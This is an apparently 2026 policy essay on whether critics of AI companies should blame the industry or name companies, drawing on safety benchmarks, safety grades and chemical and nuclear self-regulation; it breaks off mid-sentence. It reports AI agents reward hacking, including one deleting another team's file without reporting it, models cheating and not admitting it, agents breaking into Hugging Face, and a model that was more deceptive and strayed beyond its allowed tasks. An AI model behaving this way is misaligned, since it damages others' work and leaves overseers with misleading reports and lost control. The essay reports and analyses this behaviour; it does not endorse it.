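Coxon called both OpenAI and Anthropic irresponsible, but for different reasons. People who criticise only "the AI industry" can't make that distinction. Their listeners won't learn which company has the worse record, and a company that improves will get no credit for it.

### How much do the companies differ?

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a startup that tests the safety and security of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. Each model attempts 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without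 reporting the deletion.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute had published a result that sounds quite different. All five frontier models it tested on hacking tasks cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), and most would not admit it when asked. The two sets of tests used different tasks, but their results are compatible. Every company may have models that cheat, while some companies' models cheat far more often than others'. Knowing that every company's models cheat is enough to criticise the whole industry, but someone deciding which company to criticise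 or buy from also needs to know how often each company's models cheat.

Even criticism that names a company can be too broad. The claim that "Google's agents cheat" covers models with cheating rates from 8.0% of runs, for Gemini 4 Neon, to almost 63%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

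The margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the leading models are unreliable, but the margins can't explain a gap as large as the one between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it judges. It pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes detailed data for every model, but it keeps the test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the tests.

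### Grades for nine companies

Gray Swan tests models, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the companies that make them. The institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest index in July. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, which range from how a company tests for dangerous abilities to how it treats whistleblowers, and gave US-style letter grades from A to F.

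| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The experts graded each company against fixed standards rather than against its rivals, so all nine could have passed or all nine could have failed. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which is its preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A critic can use these results to argue that the whole industry is unprepared, or that Mistral is much worse than Anthropic.

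The panel's advice varied widely between companies. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It advised xAI to start by building a substantial safety team, because it had found no evidence of a meaningful one. If critics tell "the industry" to take safety more seriously, OpenAI can point to its safety team and xAI can assume that the complaint is about another company.

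These grades are less objective than they look. The experts relied mainly on public information and had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. The institute admits that it is hard to tell poor safety from poor transparency, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. The scores also partly measure agreement with a policy, because one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the public knew about the summer's break-ins.

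### Rewards for doing better

The institute hopes visible comparisons will pressure companies to improve. Suppose public criticism costs a company $100 million a year in lost sales, and better safety testing would cost $20 million. If critics condemn every company equally, whatever it does, better testing won't win back any sales. If they acknowledge the improvement and the company recovers more than $20 million of those sales, the testing pays for itself.

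There is some evidence that companies changed between the winter and summer editions of the index. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the panel credited it with publishing a more detailed safety framework. But approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union gave companies another reason to update their frameworks. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, did not return the institute's questionnaire, so a company can respond to low grades by cooperating less.

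Grading companies by name did not stop the best-scoring ones from retreating from their safety pledges either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

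### Amodei's race to the top

Anthropic's own strategy depends on people noticing differences between companies. It publishes safety methods for rivals to adopt, and it tries to use responsible practices to attract talented people, which gives other companies a reason to match those practices. It also publishes detailed risk reports to help the public oversee the industry. Amodei stresses that this strategy is not a contest to finish safe AI before a careless rival finishes dangerous AI.

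Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, other companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have done this. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

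If critics persuade engineers that every AI company is equally reckless, those engineers will have no reason to prefer Anthropic's safety practices and will probably choose a job by salary or by how interesting the work is. Anthropic would then lose an advantage in hiring, and Google would lose a reason to copy those practices.

Outsiders can't check Amodei's account, because he doesn't name the practices or the companies that took an interest in them. A company can also be interested in a practice without adopting it. And rivals can copy a retreat as easily as an improvement. The Future of Life Institute reports that some of the companies that weakened their promises to pause made those promises depend on what competitors do. The report doesn't establish who influenced whom, but weaker promises are the opposite of what a race to the top should produce.

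Dave Karpf doubts that voluntary good practice will last without government enforcement. His example is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted first in the hope that others would follow. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that banks fear large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, he expects they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the arrangement would be more like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

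Amodei relies partly on voluntary action, but in November he also proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, outside audits and limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves. The government may also spread some of these practices faster than job candidates can. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

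### Criticism that a company can answer

A criticism can name a company and still be too vague to be useful. One critic published a long post online that accused Anthropic of being untrustworthy and said, among many other things, that it was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. A commenter objected that he couldn't tell which accusations followed from evidence and which the critic had merely found plausible.

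Both companies sell products, but the commenter pointed out that they might differ greatly in how many of their staff work on them, or in how much computing power they use for products compared with safety research. Without such figures, nobody can say whether the accusation is true. He would have preferred a few well-supported claims that Anthropic had broken a clear standard. He worried that a long list of suspicions would spread distrust without giving people any particular misconduct to agree on.

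The claim that Anthropic made a promise in 2023 and dropped it in 2026 is easier to check than the claim that it cares too much about money, because anyone can compare two versions of a document. Anthropic can then explain the change, defend it or reverse it, and critics can ask other companies whether they have kept the same promise.

The commenter conceded that his standard made criticism harder. If outsiders had to prove everything before speaking, the most secretive company would also receive the least criticism, because outsiders rarely know how a company divides its staff or computing power. One solution is to criticise the secrecy, as the Future of Life Institute did when it marked down DeepSeek and Mistral for not publishing a safety framework. Anyone can verify that a framework is unpublished without inside knowledge of either company.

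### "No company can slow down alone"

Criticising the whole industry can give each company an excuse, because it may seem unfair to blame any one of them if competition forces them all to take risks. The Next Web described researchers who stay at AI companies as trapped, because they believe the danger is real but also accept the argument that "someone else" will build the technology if they don't.

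Anthropic wrote a version of this reasoning into its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and no longer commits the company to holding back training until it can guarantee adequate safeguards. The policy begins with a section called "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety". According to GovAI, these are the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. For example, a developer whose models reach certain levels of ability should give a "strong argument" that those models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

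Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations, but only the commitments it lists separately apply regardless of what its rivals do. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same structure.

Some of Anthropic's recommendations to the industry used to be unilateral commitments, so the change affects what critics can accuse the company of. If Anthropic trained a very capable model and couldn't give a strong argument that the model was safe, it would have broken its word under a unilateral commitment. Under the new policy, it would have failed to follow its own advice to the industry, and it could reply that nobody else was following that advice either.

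There is a reasonable case for the change. If Anthropic was never going to stop while its rivals carried on, the old promise was misleading, and people are better off knowing that. The new policy also has rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them, which fits Anthropic's stated aim of more transparent and accountable decisions. Critics can check whether a report exists much more easily than whether a company has "strived".

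The experts behind the *AI Safety Index* were not persuaded, and told Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, criticised the companies in general for the same retreat. In a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the index, he said the companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

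By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The institute found that all of these statements came with heavy conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that outsiders could verify, and nobody offered to go first. The statements also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide, so a company could support a pause on these terms for years without having to stop.

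### OpenAI slowed down alone

Within a few months, OpenAI had paused some of its work without waiting for its rivals. Axios reported that it paused parts of its frontier development in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused again, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI explained in a November account of how it manages risk that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

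Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

These decisions show that a company can slow down alone, at least for a short time. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and that model cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Nobody outside the company can say how much the delays contributed to that result, but they didn't force OpenAI out of the race.

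However, neither pause lasted much more than two weeks, and both followed a specific failure. OpenAI has not shown that one company could wait the extra year or two that Amodei wants for work on alignment. A developer with a three-month lead would still be ahead after losing eleven days, but not after losing a year. Critics can therefore expect any company to stop for a few weeks when its tests go wrong, whatever its rivals do. They have a weaker case for expecting one company to slow down for years by itself.

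Caution may also be good for business. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, reported that both companies were presenting themselves as careful market leaders while they prepared to sell shares. When the reporter asked about this, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois mentioned the latest training pause and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". If investors and customers reward a company for pausing, the company can less easily claim that competition leaves it no choice.

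### Do the companies mean what they say?

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, thinks people should look at what companies' lobbyists do. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do "the very opposite". His example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

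OpenAI can't easily cite competition as a reason to oppose compulsory audits. A company that audits itself voluntarily may lose time to its rivals, but a compulsory audit would apply to them too. OpenAI could consistently say that it prefers one national rule to many state ones, but it would then need to show that it was working for an equally strict national rule.

The company told Axios it was developing safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that it didn't have such a policy yet and added, "we're not alone in this." Even if other companies also lack one, this company could write its own without their permission.

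A general accusation of hypocrisy would also miss differences between companies. The Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It did not include Anthropic in that finding, but it sharply criticised Anthropic over something else.

The panel objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. The institute also reports that Amodei, asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He said the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. People who want to know what happened, or whether those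 red lines are strict enough, have to ask Anthropic and the military, because criticising the AI industry as a whole won't tell them.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms such as surveillance, hacking incidents and the use of AI in war. She thinks AI companies are more comfortable discussing a future catastrophe than these harms. But someone can worry about both. The experts who criticised Anthropic's military work also gave every company a poor grade for existential safety.

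Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think Amodei should set the pace of AI development. Amodei wants governments to require the kinds of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic less than it would cost its rivals. Karpf writes that Amodei's concern about AI "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf would like the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, to hold companies liable much more aggressively for the harm their products cause. Rules that suit Anthropic could still be good, but Karpf's criticism is a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to write them.

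Other critics go further and call the companies' warnings a plot. Some say the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful or to distract people from present harms. The most popular version is that the companies want rules that only a few large companies could meet. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all of these claims are false.

Scott Alexander first argues that experts who don't work for the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. He also mentions people who gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although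 refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander points out that the leaders who warn about AI began doing so long before they had anything to sell. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped companies could cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI developers might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept coming back to how OpenAI could raise money and win.

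Alexander adds that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". His evidence makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares. But it doesn't rebut Bores, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still lobby against an audit it finds inconvenient. It doesn't rebut Karpf either, since he already believes Amodei is sincere. Both criticise what companies do, and a company's motives are much harder to check than its lobbying.

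### One standard, with results for each company

Critics can criticise both the whole industry and individual companies by applying the same standard to every developer and publishing each result by name. A company that fails can't then excuse itself by pointing to worse rivals, and if some companies pass, the others can't say that competition made passing impossible.

Gray Swan has not set a pass mark for cheating, but critics could apply one to its results. If they decided that no agent should cheat in more than 5% of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would pass, although the margin of error for Opus 5.5 means its true rate could be above the limit. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and all the Gemini 4 models would fail. If the limit were 0.5%, every model would fail, and the same data would support a criticism of the whole industry.

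Critics could get the answer they wanted if they saw the results before setting a limit on how much cheating is acceptable. They should set the limit in advance and base it on the harm that cheating could do. An agent that cheats once in a hundred runs may be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for managing a power station.

Published results, like other criticism, would still put the most pressure on companies that care about their reputations. xAI has a failing grade and no longer returns the institute's questionnaire. Three bills proposed in the US Congress would give the results legal force. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. xAI couldn't ignore a regulator with the power to stop a release the way it can ignore a bad grade from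 a nonprofit.

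## Has shared blame made rivals cooperate in other industries?

xAI can ignore a bad grade, but if one of its models caused a disaster and the public blamed every AI company, its rivals could not ignore xAI. They would then have a selfish reason to want it to be more careful. Chemical companies and nuclear operators have both been in this position. After a disaster at one company, each industry set up a joint safety programme, but the nuclear programme had far more power over careless members.

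### Why rivals share a reputation

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare an industry's reputation to a fishery. A boat that overfishes leaves fewer fish for the others, and a company that has an accident reduces public trust in its rivals, partly because outsiders often can't tell a careful company from a careless one. Governments may also treat companies alike because it is simpler. When the US government couldn't work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee towards cleaning them up.

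The losses can be large. Barnett and King cite research in which a recall by one drug company reduced the share value of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. A company can also gain from a rival's accident if customers switch to it, so its interest in common safety rules depends partly on which effect it expects to be larger.

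Sharing a reputation also tempts companies to let others earn the public's trust, since they all benefit from it whether or not they helped. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem, known as free riding, and two others. These are adverse selection, in which the worst companies join a safety programme to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, in which companies make less effort once they have joined.

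### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Anderson had an obvious motive for spreading the blame, but his competitors agreed. Dave Buzelli, a vice president at Dow Chemical, recalled realising that Dow could have the best safety record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident.

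Buzelli was right about public opinion. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the chemical industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from the rest. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

The American chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, almost five years after Bhopal. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association,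 whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987, and followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of the most toxic ones, such as arsenic, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless one. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

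The companies that joined were already dirtier than similar companies, and they improved no faster afterwards, or even more slowly in some statistical models. Companies that joined or left partway through showed no significant change, so King and Lenox are more confident that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to companies that had not joined. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). If he is right, public anger at the whole industry reduced pollution, but not through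 the programme the industry set up in response.

Later research on pollution was more critical of Responsible Care. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. They used facts such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed to separate the programme's effect from differences in the kind of firm that joined. Researchers disagree about voluntary programmes in general, though, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe both sides as equally convinced.

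Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. Estimates of how many accidents it prevented range from about 0.7 to 3 a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. Critics of AI companies worry more about accidents than about anything like steady pollution, so judging the programme by the pollution studies alone may understate how useful it is as a model.

### Protecting a reputation without reducing the danger

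Barnett and King asked whether Responsible Care protected companies from each other's accidents. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they estimated how the shares of other companies with chemical operations would normally have moved, given what the stock market did, and compared this with how they actually moved over the next five days. Their sample covered 735 firms.

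Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of the Responsible Care programme, it cost them about 1.1%. After the programme began, the loss was negligible.

The improvement came when the company at fault belonged to Responsible Care, and it helped members and non-members equally, so members were paying for a benefit their rivals got free. Barnett and King can't fully explain why members kept paying, though large chemical companies may have pressured the smaller ones they buy from.

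Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the estimate for that period rests on few accidents. Another possible explanation is that investors calmed down as they forgot about Bhopal. Barnett and King checked for this and found no significant effect of the time since the disaster, but they did not directly observe what changed investors' minds.

They think the most likely explanation is better communication. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and spent millions of dollars on advertising. The industry also improved its emergency centre, which connected people dealing with an accident to experts on the chemicals involved. One city manager said he had lost many of his fears about a local Exxon plant after learning how much testing and monitoring it did. His new view may have been more accurate. But investors stopped marking down rivals' shares in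 a period when members were cutting pollution no faster than other companies.

King and Lenox's explanation is that people who share a fishery have to save the fish, whereas a trade association can protect its members by changing what the public thinks. A common standard can even act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. Criticising an industry without naming anyone has the same drawback.

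AI developers could also respond to industry-wide criticism by forming a joint body that publishes reassuring reports and answers journalists quickly after an incident. If this worked, a break-in at OpenAI would do less damage to Google, and Google would have less reason to care whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

Responsible Care eventually became stricter. Barnett and King report that its leadership changed, partly because of research suggesting that it had not reduced pollution, and that the association reportedly disciplined some lax members. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents at American chemical plants, independent certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005, more than 20 years after Bhopal.

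Without the law that made every large plant report its emissions, researchers could not have shown that the programme was failing. King and Lenox think a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody publishes a comparable count of dangerous incidents for every AI developer.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set safety standards and inspect one another's plants. Its founding chairman said that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident anywhere in the country would affect them all.

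The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his book, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from this idea. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, he describes the industry's safety practices before the accident as appalling. He calls the change in its safety standards extraordinary and credits much of it to INPO.

INPO's inspections are much more demanding than the self-assessments in Responsible Care. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the official report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the inspections worked by then. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and a week or two reviewing their findings. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for up to two years. The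 rest came from other operators for that one inspection, so engineers saw how their counterparts ran other plants and took what they learned back to their own.

INPO gave each plant a numerical grade and kept it confidential. James Ellis, who ran INPO, said operators took its assessments seriously partly because of industry pressure and insurance rates. Confidentiality probably makes staff more willing to admit problems, since their answers won't end up in the news. But the public can't use secret grades to avoid or criticise the worst operator, so someone else has to act on them. The public can use the Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies this way because they are published.

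The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant, plays this role. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the agency its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the agency inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. The agency and the plants' insurers also do their own inspections.

The law also gives operators a financial reason to watch each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator covers the first $300 million of damage that an accident does to others, and beyond that the whole industry shares a liability of more than $10 billion. Oil and Gas Investor's *Oil spill liability solution* gives these figures and credits the arrangement with leading to INPO. However, the Act was already in force before the 1979 accident, and operators founded INPO only afterwards, so liability cannot be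 the whole explanation.

INPO's effect on nuclear safety is harder to measure. Its leaders told the oil spill investigators that self-regulation had transformed the industry's safety (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*), but they were describing their own work. Every American nuclear operator takes part, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. Stricter government regulation and the operators' growing experience could also explain some of the improvement. The case shows that companies will accept intrusive inspection by their peers, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many accidents the inspections prevented.

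### How activists choose a company

Activists can create shared blame without an accident, by attacking one company in the hope of changing the others. In *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, Lenox and Eesley (2009) studied boycotts and protests of this kind using a record of environmental campaigns against American firms from 1988 to 2003. Activists use these tactics to try to change a company's behaviour directly instead of asking the government to do it.

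Activists don't necessarily target the worst offender. Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox report in *Through the mud or in the boardroom* that earlier studies found activists tended to target companies that were larger, more visible and closer to consumers. Barnett and King point out that protesters singled out Nike and Starbucks over working conditions at their suppliers, although conditions at rivals' suppliers were no better. Such targeting can seem unfair to the company, but it worries the whole industry because any well-known company could be next.

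Targeting one company is also easier for a campaign's supporters. A motorist can boycott one oil company by using another's petrol stations, but would have to give up the car to boycott them all. Users of ChatGPT can switch to a rival. If OpenAI gave in to a boycott, Google might make the same change before activists targeted it.

But a company that makes a good target may not give way. A large company has more sales to lose in a boycott, but also more money to outlast it. Activists looking for an easy win may choose the company that already cares most about its reputation, which is the problem Scott Alexander foresaw with shaming AI developers. A consumer campaign would also put little pressure on a developer that sells mainly to governments or gives its models away.

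### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists three features of programmes that work: pressure on members from activists or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on whether members comply, and a forum for negotiating new rules. The histories of the chemical and nuclear power industries suggest that the number of companies, the kind of accident and the rewards for lagging behind also matter.

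| Condition | Nuclear power after 1979 | Chemicals, 1989–2000 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Yes, 26 operators by 2011 | No, about 1,500 firms | Yes, but in rival countries |
| Visible accident | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | Break-ins that did little damage |
| Outside inspection | Peers, regulator and insurers | Not required | Beginning, and uneven |
| Penalties | Shutdown, higher insurance costs | Expulsion, never used | In the US, mainly damage to reputation |
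| No advantage from lagging | Largely | No | No |

The AI industry's biggest advantage for cooperation is its small number of companies. A handful of developers can meet in one room and notice if one of them breaks an agreement, which 1,500 chemical firms could not. But American developers have little influence over their Chinese competitors, a problem nuclear operators didn't have because they all answered to the same regulator.

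The break-ins of 2026 did little damage and many people had not heard of them, but an accident does not have to be deadly to change an industry. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, yet it alarmed nuclear operators because they can't run a reactor without the government's permission. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists this need for permission among the similarities between nuclear power and offshore oil. American AI developers need no such licence, so a comparable accident might alarm them less.

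In both industries, the accident led people to blame every company, without critics having to persuade them. These cases support the idea that shared blame can make rivals cooperate, but they provide little evidence about whether critics can create that blame by accusing the whole industry.

Outside inspection of AI has started, with Anthropic's embedded evaluators and the White House request that developers hire auditors. Inspection without penalties may not be enough, and voluntary schemes have failed badly in other industries. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a programme that began in 2004 and left big American investment banks to assess their own risks. The head of the agency responsible ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices could hurt them. Electric utilities also persuaded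 the government to rely on their voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

AI differs most from nuclear power in how much a company can gain by being less careful. King and Lenox note that regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, so a plant that closed for repairs had little reason to fear losing customers to another plant. An AI developer that stops for six months could lose many of its customers.

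Enforced standards are still possible when companies compete. Airlines compete for passengers, but they must all follow the same federal safety rules. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though flights increased at least tenfold.

Shared liability could also change what competitors want. Suppose that an AI company loses $100 million in reputation and sales whenever a rival has a serious accident, and that the chance of one is 10% a year. Joint inspections that halved this chance would save the company an average of $5 million a year:

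0.05 × $100 million = $5 million

If taking part cost the company $20 million a year in delays, it would refuse, unless it also expected the inspections to prevent accidents of its own that it couldn't prevent for less money by itself. But suppose the law also made it pay $1 billion towards the damage from a rival's accident, as nuclear operators have to pay towards each other's. The inspections would then save it $55 million a year, and it would have good reason to insist that its rivals let the inspectors in.

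## How could AI developers turn a shared worry into a shared slowdown?

An AI company may believe that everyone, including itself, would be better off if all developers slowed down, and still keep racing. It might not trust its rivals to slow down, or it might be tempted to overtake them once they do. A simple game shows why distrust and temptation need different solutions.

### A game with two companies

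Two companies each choose between pacing and racing, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one company, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If its rival slows down, a company gets 5 points by racing and 4 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust can't solve it, because even a company that was certain its rival would slow down would do better by racing.

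A penalty for racing could solve this problem. If the penalty is above 1, racing alone yields less than the 4 each company gets when both pace, so two companies that are already pacing have no reason to stop. But a company that expects its rival to race will still race unless the penalty is above 2. With a penalty that high, pacing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

The penalty has to fall on companies that race. Suppose that public anger at the whole industry lowers every AI company's payoff by 1.5, whether or not it races. Racing is still the better choice. To change that, critics or regulators have to know which companies are racing and treat them differently from those that aren't.

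Now suppose that a company that races alone gets only 3, perhaps because it might cause a catastrophe that ruins it too. Each company would rather pace if the other paces, since 4 is more than 3, but race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each is tempted to chase a hare in case the others leave.

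If *q* is the chance that the rival paces, pacing pays 4*q* on average, and racing pays 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Pacing is better when:

4*q* > *q* + 2, so *q* > 2/3

A company should therefore pace once it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Public statements can help by making each company more confident that the other will pace. They work better than private assurances because each company must also consider what the other expects. If OpenAI had decided to pace but thought that Anthropic didn't believe it, OpenAI would expect Anthropic to race and so would race too.

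In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a problem with such promises. A company that intends to race still wants its rival to pace, because its own payoff is then 3 instead of 2. It would promise to pace whether or not it planned to, so a promise with no penalty for breaking it reveals little about the company's plans.

Penalties and trust can also work together. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 1.5 on racing is too small to make pacing the best choice in every case, but it turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each company needs to be only 50% sure that the other will pace for pacing to be worthwhile.

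### Which game is the AI race?

A developer that slows down alone risks defeat, which is why Axios called the AI race a "classic prisoner's dilemma." But the same risk exists in a stag hunt. To tell which game the developers are in, we would have to know what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals would slow down.

Some people think a rival country would race anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an agreement to limit superintelligence would be very unstable, because breaking it could bring an enormous advantage and a country a few months behind might never catch up.

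The danger of catastrophe counts in the other direction. Suppose that joint pacing is worth 0, winning the race is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs 9. If racing has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, then racing while the rival paces is worth:

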